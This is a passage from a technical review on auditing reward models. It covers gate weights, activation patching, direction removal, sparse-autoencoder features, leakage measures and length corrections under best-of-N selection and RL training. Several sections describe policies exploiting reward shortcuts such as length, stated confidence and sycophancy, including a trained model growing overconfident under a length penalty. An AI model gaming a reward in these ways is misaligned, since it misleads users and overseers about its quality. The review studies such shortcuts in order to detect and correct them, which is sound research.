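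He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested such explanations more strictly. If an attribute explains a preference, adding it to the losing response should raise the reward, and removing it from the winning response should lower it. Attributes chosen from the list of Jiang and colleagues passed both parts in only 19% to 23% of cases, depending on the reward model. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote freely passed in 35% to 38%. He, Wu and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations that pass, but these passed for only 38% to 48% of new pairs. The comparison favors their method, which learned from this kind of test, and broad attributes such as "engagement" are hard to add or remove cleanly. Still, attributes that seem to explain a preference often fail this test.

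### When an edit changes more than its target

RATE's correction fails when an unwanted change depends on the direction of the edit. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o rewrote a positive response to make it negative. The original listed what a criminal justice degree enables a graduate to do, and the rewrite listed what it leaves a graduate "unable to" do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the edit. The estimated effect of sentiment is 0.068 from a single rewrite and 0.070 from RATE. But the edit changed the facts as well as the tone, and a second rewrite can't separate their effects because the facts change back along with the tone.

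The styles in RM-Bench also differ in content. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove Markdown without altering the content, yet the average correct response in the safety domain shrank from 385 tokens to 172, and formatting symbols are unlikely to account for that much of the text. In chat, the concise version averages 40 tokens and the formatted one 423. A reward model that prefers a long response with one error to a correct one-sentence response may be rewarding the accurate information in the long one. Hard accuracy therefore probably overstates how much style alone affects these models' scores.

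Fixed rules can make cleaner edits than a language model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses rules that delete one behavior, such as a concluding summary, and keep the remaining text word for word. In a check of 10,907 responses with deleted summaries, none had lost its answer line. But 13% of the sentences that the disclaimer rule removed were not disclaimers. Rules like these work for behaviors with a recognizable form, but they can't make a response more empathetic.

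Researchers who need a language model to make the edits can at least check them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a step that marks each edit as a pass or a fail. In its printed example, all five attempts to make a response worse passed, but the attempt to make it more concise failed. Checking only the target attribute isn't enough, because the degree example would pass a check for negative sentiment.

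Edited text may also differ from the text that the reward model usually scores. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite conversational responses twice, the distribution of ArmoRM's rewards shifted, even though the responses were back to their original sentiment. RATE compares rewritten responses with each other, so it measures an attribute's effect on writing that resembles GPT-4o's. The effect on less polished text could be different. Results can also depend on the form of the edit. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, one correction for formatting was too strong on one new edit template, reduced the effect on another and increased it on a third.

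Rare attributes are the hardest to test by rewriting, since some are rare because they don't suit most responses. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o rewrote it to ask whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They avoided datasets with many such cases, but a developer who wants to test humor in answers to tax questions may not be able to.

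Rarity also changes what the average effect means. RATE's overall estimate averages the effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it and the effect of adding it to responses that don't, weighted by the number of responses in each group. If 0.5% of responses are funny, 99.5% of the weight is on adding jokes to serious answers. The effect of removing jokes from funny responses may be more relevant, but a set of 10,000 responses would include only 50 funny ones.

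A control edit would make such tests more informative. Suppose inserting a 25-word joke raises a humor head's score by 0.20. The researcher could then insert a serious sentence of the same length in the same place instead. If that raised the score by 0.15, the joke's humor would account for only 0.05 of the increase, and the head would be responding mostly to added text. People would still have to judge whether the joke was funny, because a bad joke should raise the score very little.

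## Evidence from gates and internal activations

When a reward model's parameters are public, researchers can read the weights that the gate assigns to a prompt, split a decision into each attribute's contribution, and examine the hidden states that produce the attribute scores. These methods don't require editing the text, which might also change features other than the one being tested. But researchers still have to decide what the numbers inside the model represent, and they could get this wrong.

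### What a gate weight leaves out

ArmoRM's gate applies the same weights to both responses to a prompt, so a high weight on an attribute can't show whether the responses score differently on it, or which response scores higher.

The table gives invented values for a programming question. Response A is correct, and response B is more elaborate but wrong.

| Attribute | Gate weight | Score of A minus score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
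|---|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Safety | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Code complexity has more than twice the weight of correctness, but its contribution to the score difference is smaller and favors the losing response. Response A scores 0.04 higher because of correctness. A developer who looked only at the gate would probably conclude that complexity had determined the result.

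In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained mixture-of-experts reward models with 20 experts each on two datasets, a general preference mixture called 700K and a collection of Reddit answers. To name an expert, they took the ten response pairs where its signal was strongest and asked GPT-5 what those pairs had in common. They compared three signals: the gate weight, the size of the difference between the expert's two scores, and the size of the expert's contribution.

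The kind of name produced depended on the signal used. On Reddit, gate weights mostly produced names that described topics, such as requests for baking advice. Score differences produced names that described qualities of a response, such as detailed explanations instead of brief assertions. Contributions often produced names that described both, such as legal questions answered with citations of statutes.

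The researchers then took the 1% to 10% of pairs with the strongest signal for each expert and checked how well these pairs represented the expert's role. All three rows below come from the same model trained on the Reddit data.

| Pairs chosen by | Expert agrees with the full model | Removing the expert changes the decision | Expert alone picks the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
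| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

Contributions have a clear advantage in the first column, but some of it comes from the test itself, because a large contribution moves the total toward its own sign. Suppose the other 19 experts' contributions add up to a normally distributed random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to this expert's contribution. An expert that contributes 0.5 will match the final decision 69% of the time, and one that contributes 1.5 will match it 93% of the time, whatever either expert measures.

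Choosing pairs by contribution has no advantage on the removal test, which is stricter. Removing an expert reverses a decision only if its contribution favors the winner and is larger than the winner's lead. In the programming example, removing correctness turns A's lead of 0.04 into a deficit of 0.06, while removing code complexity only widens the lead. In the Reddit model, removing the expert left the decision unchanged on about 92% of the pairs chosen by contribution. The largest contributions may tend to occur in pairs where the other experts also prefer the same response. Comparing an expert's contribution with the lead would be a better way to find the decisions that depend on that expert than looking for the largest contributions.

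### The same accuracy from different experts

The experts specialize because Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training loss. The first pushes each decision to depend on few experts, the second spreads contributions evenly over all the experts, and the third discourages experts from contributing to the same pairs. Without these terms, the experts became nearly identical. Each one agreed with the full model 99.8% of the time on its strongest pairs, but removing it changed only 0.02% of decisions, so high agreement with the model doesn't show that an expert has a distinct role.

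Preference accuracy hardly depended on these training terms. Across 12 settings, it stayed between 70.1% and 71.4%, while the share of decisions that changed when an expert was removed ranged from 0% to 10%. The preference data evidently allow many ways of dividing the reward among experts, and the training terms determine which one the model learns. ArmoRM has less freedom because attribute ratings determine its heads. But its heads overlap a great deal, so its gate could probably also move weight between similar ones without losing much accuracy.

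The even-use term discourages experts from specializing in rare attributes. With 20 experts, it favors a model in which each supplies about 5% of the contributions. If 0.5% of pairs differ in humor, an expert that responded only to humor could supply at most about 0.5%. Training would push that expert to respond to other differences too, and its ten strongest pairs might then have nothing to do with humor.

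Contributions can still point to a possible shortcut. On the 700K data, GPT-5 described one expert as favoring long conversational elaborations over concise answers, and two others as favoring generic or tangential exposition over direct answers. A list of gate weights would not have shown this, because each description is about the response, not the prompt. Three other experts, however, got the same name, exact adherence to output-format constraints. They may be duplicates, or ten examples may be too few to tell them apart.

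### Attribution and patching inside the network

A contribution shows which attribute score affected a decision, but not what in the response affected the score. To investigate that, researchers have adapted methods for studying the internals of language models. The *reward-lens* library includes two of the main ones, linear attribution and activation patching.

Linear attribution relies on the way a transformer builds its final hidden state. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total. With 32 layers, the final state at the last token is

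$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31}\big(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\big),$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the initial representation of the token. The reward is $w \cdot h_{\text{final}}$ plus a constant, so multiplying each term by $w$ splits the reward into 64 parts and a small remainder. (This treats the normalization before the output as if it were part of $w$.) Subtracting the values for the rejected response from those for the preferred one shows how much each part directly adds to the lead.

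In an activation patching experiment, the researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces the output of one part with its output on the rejected response, and lets the later layers continue. The change in reward is that part's effect. Suppose layer 3 detects an insult and layer 30 responds by lowering the reward. Attribution gives all the credit to layer 30, since only its output points along $w$. Patching should show an effect for both layers, unless some other part of the network also detects the insult.

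The paper compares attribution with patching on ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model. The average rank correlation between the size of a part's attribution and the size of its patching effect is −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These correlations come from only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, although other analyses in the paper use about 695 pairs per model. The individual values range from −0.45 to 0.13, and the paper says to treat them as point estimates.

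Some of the disagreement may also come from how the library patches. It copies activations only up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token of the preferred one keeps its original last-layer output, and patching that layer cannot affect the reward. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward part had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching the late feed-forward parts had almost no effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with other paths compensating for the missing output. But no later layer exists to compensate for the last one, so replacing its output at the final token should change the reward by about its attribution.

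Patching the first feed-forward part changed the reward by 30.3 points, almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between paired helpfulness responses. The patch matches tokens by position, so it probably gave later layers a mix of mismatched words that neither response would produce. The general warning is sound, since a direct contribution is not the same as a causal effect, but the reported correlations are poor evidence of how much the two usually differ.

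### Which direction represents ArmoRM's reward

Another problem with the ArmoRM results is that *reward-lens* by default uses the average of the model's 19 attribute directions as $w$ and ignores the gate. The paper calls this an approximation for aggregate analyses. On a single pair, the average can favor a different response than the gated reward does. If A's deficit in code complexity were 0.20 instead of 0.10 in the programming example, the gated reward would favor B by 0.02, but an equal average of the three scores would favor A by 0.07. An analysis of the average direction would then explain a preference for A, although the model prefers B.

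A better direction for each prompt is the sum of the 19 heads, weighted as the gate weights them. The library can also return each head separately, which is more useful for finding a predictor shortcut because the researcher can examine which parts of the network raise the correctness score when a response gets longer.

The library also extracts directions meant to represent concepts. For each concept, such as confidence, it takes pairs of texts that differ in that concept and finds the direction in which their hidden states differ. It then measures the cosine between this direction and $w$. The cosine is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Skywork, the cosines for agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging were all between 0.25 and 0.34.

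Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet their directions point toward a higher reward to almost the same degree (cosines of 0.26 and 0.25). The six directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named for, perhaps the general fluency or length of the positive examples. As a causal check, the paper adds each direction to the hidden state and measures how much the reward rises. For Skywork, the rise divided by the cosine is 2.8 to 2.9 for every concept, so the check adds little to the cosines. It confirms that moving along a direction raises the reward, but it can't confirm that the direction represents a concept such as hedging.

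### Removing a direction

If a shortcut lies along one direction, researchers can try to remove it. The team behind *One Bias After Another* did this for five reward models. For length, they averaged the final hidden states of verbose correct solutions to math problems, subtracted the average for concise correct solutions, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction $p$, they replaced each hidden state $h$ with

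$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With a linear output layer, this is the same as editing the layer, because

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The method therefore needs no retraining, and the number $w \cdot p$ shows how strongly the reward depends on the direction.

The team then repeated its math test with concise and verbose correct solutions. The table shows each model's accuracy with the verbose version minus its accuracy with the concise one, in percentage points. This difference would be zero for a model that verbosity didn't affect.

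| Reward model | Gap before removal | Gap after removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The gap shrank for all five models, though only slightly for the last. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is near chance. Its earlier above-chance accuracy on those pairs had come almost entirely from length. For the other four models, removal raised accuracy on verbose solutions and barely changed it on concise ones.

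Removal also worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Before the intervention, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterward, the penalty was no more than 2 points for any model, and two models slightly favored the hedged answers.

The results for answer position were mixed. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct option fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and for Skywork Llama 8B it didn't fall.

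The method failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models would otherwise have judged correctly, they still preferred the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. The team could not reduce this without trade-offs, such as less agreement with users who were right. That makes sense because agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a fixed direction for agreement treats both cases alike.

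Removing a direction also removes any useful information that lies along it. In one test, the team attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the models preferred high confidence on the questions they judged correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

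On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench benchmark, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. It rose partly because this model had penalized verbosity on the math problems, so removing the penalty helped long responses. The RewardBench 2 correlations also pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. On a new set of math questions with 64 candidate solutions each, the correlation within a question moved toward zero for all five models, and its average magnitude fell from 0.076 to 0.007.

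All five are single-score models. In an attribute-weighted model, a developer could apply the same edit to only one head. Suppose response B lies 2 units further along the length direction than response A, and the dot product with that direction is 0.30 for the verbosity head and 0.10 for the correctness head. Length then makes B's verbosity score 0.60 higher than A's, as it should, and its correctness score 0.20 higher. Removing the direction from the correctness head would remove that 0.20, including any part of it that reflected necessary facts in the longer response.

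Rare attributes such as humor are less of an obstacle here than in regression, because the team needed only 500 examples for most of its directions and a language model can write that many jokes. But as with PrefPalette's predictors, any recurring quirk in the model's jokes would end up in the humor direction.

### Features that get their names afterward

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which puts a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model so that directions don't have to be chosen in advance. WIMHF uses the same type of network to discover features, but SARM applies it to the hidden state of a single response instead of the difference between two.

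They first trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, it has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and attached a linear layer that gives each feature a weight, so that the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

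where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. They trained the weights and the lower half of the language model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and kept the autoencoder's encoder frozen. Finally, GPT-4o named the features from passages that activated them.

The model is accurate, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version whose encoder started from random values, so the learned features help. Many of the features' names also fit their weights. For example, a feature that GPT-4o associated with harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one associated with ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071.

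The published passages give some reason to doubt the feature labels. One of the three passages for the ethics feature is a stock closing line, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature that rewarded polite endings would be a shortcut. A sentence about the benefits of reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings.

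A positive weight also doesn't show that a feature determines preferences. The programming feature has a weight of +0.00080, but both responses to a programming question will usually activate it. Most of its effect then cancels, as other effects of topic do. It matters only when it is more active for one response than the other.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench to find the feature most closely associated with safe responses, then changed its weight. On RewardBench 2, this raised the rewards of preferred responses to safety prompts and left other rewards largely unchanged. The result is useful because it holds on a second benchmark, but it doesn't show what the feature measures. Changing a weight can only affect responses for which the feature is active, so the experiment only shows where the feature is active. A feature that detected refusal phrases would probably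 give the same result. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a better test, since refusing them is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such names stay accurate on new examples. They trained SARM on their own two datasets, then gave a language model a feature's description and two responses to the same prompt, and asked which response fit the description better. They correlated the language model's answers with the feature's actual signal and called the result fidelity.

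| Method | Fidelity, 700K | Fidelity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| WIMHF | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Experts named by gate weight | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Experts named by contribution | 0.36 | 0.42 |

SARM's names score 0.06, which means they are almost no help in predicting how its features respond to new text. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because SARM names features from single responses and the test uses pairs. The SARM and WIMHF figures also come from one training run each, and the researchers were evaluating competitors of their own method. Even the best names predict the signal only moderately well.

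Features for rare attributes are the hardest to name. Zhang and colleagues could not name all of the autoencoder's features, partly because some were rarely active and the benchmark was too small to supply enough passages that activated them. A feature for humor might exist and have a substantial weight without anyone knowing that it represents humor.

### Measuring leakage

A score can have a good name and still carry other information. Researchers have studied this problem in concept-bottleneck models like the one from Laguna and colleagues. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted attributes $\hat c$ provide about the label $y$ beyond what the true attributes $c$ already provide:

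$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Each $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. To estimate the leakage, a researcher trains two classifiers and compares their average loss on held-out data. For a reward model, the first would predict the preferred response from human attribute ratings, and the second from those ratings plus the model's attribute scores. If the losses were 0.60 and 0.55 nats, the estimated leakage would be 0.05 nats. Without leakage, the model's scores would not improve predictions made from the true attribute values.

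Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the predicted attributes. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as they reduced this information, most consistently when the classifiers used XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage and reflects errors in the classifiers. The tests support using the measure to compare models more than they support relying on any single estimate.

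Applying the leakage measure to a reward model requires true attribute values, and human ratings are a noisy substitute. Suppose a rating is half signal and half noise, while the predictor measures the attribute perfectly. The predictor's score then adds a lot of information about preferences, which the measure wrongly counts as leakage. Averaging several ratings per response would reduce this error.

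Some leakage is also harmless. If human raters record only whether a response contains a joke, but the humor score also reflects how funny the joke is, the extra information counts as leakage. The score still measures humor, arguably better than the ratings do. But a humor score that reflects length could produce an equally large estimate. Giving both classifiers the response's length as well is one way to tell these cases apart. If the estimate drops to zero, the extra information was probably length or something closely tied to it.

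The measure can also miss serious faults. Suppose a humor head copied the correctness score. Anyone who already knew the true correctness would learn nothing new from the head, so the estimated leakage would be zero even though the head did not measure humor at all.

Rarity makes an attribute's weight hard to estimate, but it also allows a simpler test that would catch this fault. If human raters judge 99.5% of 10,000 pairs to be tied on humor, a valid humor score should not predict which response people preferred in those 9,950 pairs. If the response with the higher humor score won 60% of them, the score would be picking up something other than humor, unless the raters had missed a lot of jokes. The margin of error would be only about one percentage point.

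## Experiments that correct or optimize the reward

Experiments on edited responses and internal activations show how a reward model scores existing text. But developers use rewards to pick the best of many new responses or to train a language model, and either use can magnify a dependence on length that looked negligible on test pairs. To look for such a dependence, researchers can correct the reward for a suspected shortcut, select strongly for high reward, or do both, and then check how the selected responses change.

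### ArmoRM's verbosity penalty

ArmoRM's gate can't produce a negative weight. Most of the model's attribute scores rise with verbosity, so a weighted average of them would favor long responses almost regardless of the weights. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score before the gate combines them:

$$a_k' = a_k - \lambda_k\,a_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

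They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score has zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score across the responses in UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values.

A correction that works for a whole dataset can fail in parts of it. Suppose the correctness and verbosity scores both have mean 0 and variance 1, and consider ordinary correlations for simplicity. If the overall correlation is 0.6, the right multiple is also 0.6. In a domain where the original correlation is $\rho$, the corrected correctness score then correlates with verbosity at

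$$\frac{\rho - 0.6}{\sqrt{1 + 0.6^2 - 2(0.6)\rho}}.$$

The table applies this to an invented dataset where a third of the responses are about coding and the rest are essays, with the same means and variances in both domains.

| Domain | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.20 | −0.38 |
| Essays | 0.80 | +0.32 |
| All responses | 0.60 | 0 |

The penalty removes the correlation from the combined data, but in coding it turns a weak bias toward verbose answers into a stronger bias toward terse ones. In essays, part of the original bias remains.

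The same arithmetic applies to responses to a single prompt. If the correlation is 0.6 across all responses but only 0.2 among responses to the same prompt, and the two scores vary equally within prompts, the penalty again produces a correlation of −0.38 among the responses the model has to choose between. ArmoRM may well have this problem, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 81% of the variance in its combined reward is between prompts.

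The penalty also uses predicted verbosity instead of measured length. Suppose that correctness scores correlate with length at 0.6, verbosity scores correlate with length at 0.7, and the two scores are related only through length. The two scores then correlate at 0.42. Subtracting 0.42 times the verbosity score removes that correlation, but the corrected correctness score still correlates with length at 0.34.

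The final reward could still be correlated with verbosity even if every adjusted score were not. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that ArmoRM applies the condition to each attribute's score before the gate combines the scores using weights that vary by prompt. In the example above, a gate that gave correctness a large weight on essays and a small one on coding questions would produce a reward that still favored verbose responses overall.

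Wang and colleagues don't report the multiples they used, compare ArmoRM with a version that lacks the penalty, or train a language model on its reward. We therefore can't tell from their RewardBench results how much the penalty helped. It may also have removed legitimate credit for longer, more complete answers.

### A length correction under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length corrections still work in best-of-N selection, where a developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. They had a small Llama 3.2 model write 64 responses to each prompt and scored them with the same five single-score reward models as *One Bias After Another*.

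One correction, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the curve's value from each reward. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when calculated over all responses to all prompts. But best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts, on AlpacaEval and on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K.

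| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction helped DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models. Among the four newer models, the correlation grew stronger in three on AlpacaEval and in all four on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, the newer models ended up favoring shorter responses, the reverse of their original bias.

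Differences between prompts can explain this pattern. Suppose requests for essays get long responses with high rewards, and simple factual questions get short responses with low rewards. The fitted curve then rises steeply with length, even if length hardly affects the choice between two essays. Subtracting the curve would still penalize the longer essay. In math, harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower rewards. The curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would give longer solutions a bonus.

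Selecting the response with the highest reward magnifies the effect of even a small correlation between reward and length. If both are normally distributed, the highest reward among 64 responses is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the selected response's length differs from the mean by an average of 2.34 times the correlation, also in standard deviations. For the smallest Skywork model on AlpacaEval, the selected response would be 0.21 standard deviations longer than average before the correction and 0.53 shorter after it.

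Correcting the reward had a modest effect on quality. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, responses selected with the corrected reward beat those selected with the original reward between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. The corrected reward did significantly worse for two models and significantly better for two. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for the AllenAI model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the others.

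*One Bias After Another* removes the length direction from the hidden state. On AlpacaEval, this brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and raised the win rate above 50% for four. For the AllenAI model, the correlation moved from −0.061 to −0.011, but the win rate fell to 46.2%, lower than with the curve, so less dependence on length evidently doesn't guarantee better choices. The comparison may favor direction removal, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop that method and their team ran the competing correction without tuning it for each model.

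A developer could make the same mistake in more places with an attribute-weighted model, because they could correct each head or the combined reward. Fitting the correction to differences between responses to the same prompt would avoid the problem with pooled data, but the size of the correction might still need to vary by domain.

### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when a correction reduces one bias but leads the optimized model to exploit another. This can happen even if the second bias's weight stays the same, because optimization depends on which features occur together in the responses the language model can write.

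Suppose a reward gives a weight of 1 each to length, expressed confidence and true quality, and the features of the language model's responses are normally distributed with variance 1. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength $\beta$. The average of feature $i$ then shifts by

$$\text{shift}_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j w_j\,\text{cov}(i,j).$$

Let $\beta$ be 1. Shorter responses tend to hedge less, so length and confidence correlate at −0.5. Length and quality correlate at 0.2, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The table shows the shifts before and after a developer sets the weight on length to zero.

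| Feature | Shift with length rewarded | Shift with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.2 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward doubles the increase in confidence, even though the weight on confidence is 1 in both cases. Rewarding length had limited this increase because longer responses tend to be less confident. Quality rises less than before. A developer who inspected only the attribute weights would see only that length had been removed.

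Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss such effects entirely. They construct four language models with identical test data and rewards. The same correction succeeds with the first model, improves quality but shifts another bias with the second, harms quality and shifts another bias with the third, and only harms quality with the fourth. No score calculated from the test data could distinguish these outcomes, even if it included the true quality of every test response. This result holds only when the test responses come from a different distribution than the language model's own. If they come from the model itself and the penalty strength is known, the outcome can be estimated by reweighting them, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the model rarely writes.

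They also looked for substitution in actual training, using a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. The reward was a Skywork model's score minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in the response. They trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt, using four random seeds for each value of $\lambda$.

| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
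|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form answers | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the stronger penalty, the model gave more wrong answers to trivia questions and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence near their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

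The experiment provides stronger evidence that accuracy fell than it does for why. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model was earning reward by sounding confident, and a strong length penalty could have damaged its answers in some other way. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

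Sycophancy is another shortcut that a length correction might strengthen. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. At four or five characters per token, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would favor the endorsing response by 2 to 2.5 points.

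This is an observed association, and it depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. When the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, whether they sided with the writer was not reliably related to the length of the original response. The length penalty in the training experiment also didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer after a user questioned it. Lamparth and colleagues cite other work in which training a language model to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity increased both, which suggests that the association can also run in the opposite direction. Developers therefore need to measure the association in the responses they plan to optimize.

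### What optimization reveals about the original reward

Optimizing a reward can expose a shortcut before anyone tries to correct it. In an influential early example, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between conversational responses (RLCD). In all three settings, training raised the reward and made responses longer.

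To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward improved within each bin. Improvement at the same length accounted for about 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The share may be higher on Stack partly because its starting responses were already close to the maximum length.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

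$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. This is a white-box proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for human preference whose formula is completely known. It contains no score for correctness, relevance or anything else about the content. Language models acting as simulated human judges compared the results with responses from the original model.

| Method | Win rate, WebGPT | Win rate, Stack | Win rate, RLCD |
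|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Training on length alone, without a penalty for leaving the original model | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Choosing the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward. The judges' possible preference for longer text may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave an average length of 141 tokens and a 48% win rate, while training on length gave 118 tokens and a 56% win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the original model discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to add description to make its responses longer.

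This result suggests that in an attribute-weighted model, a reward labeled "helpfulness" could improve a language model's win rate while measuring little besides length. Rewarding relevance can also have a hidden effect on length. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Wu and colleagues used separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Increasing the weight on relevance shortened the responses and lowered their factuality and completeness scores. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as competition between objectives, but the relevance weight may have acted partly as a length penalty. The scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't establish whether the responses became less factual.

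Singhal and colleagues also investigated how reward models come to depend on length. Always choosing the longer response would match the preference label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, so the imbalance in the data was fairly small. They tracked the reward gap between the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, but when the model strongly preferred one response, it was usually the longer one, whether that preference was right or wrong. A minority of easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced what the model learned.

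These reward models are old and were not very accurate. On WebGPT, the standard model agreed with 61.5% of labels, and its rewards had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. In the more recent study, none of the five reward models had a correlation with length above 0.17 on AlpacaEval before correction. The prompts and responses differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the finding that length accounts for nearly all of the reward gain probably doesn't apply to current models.

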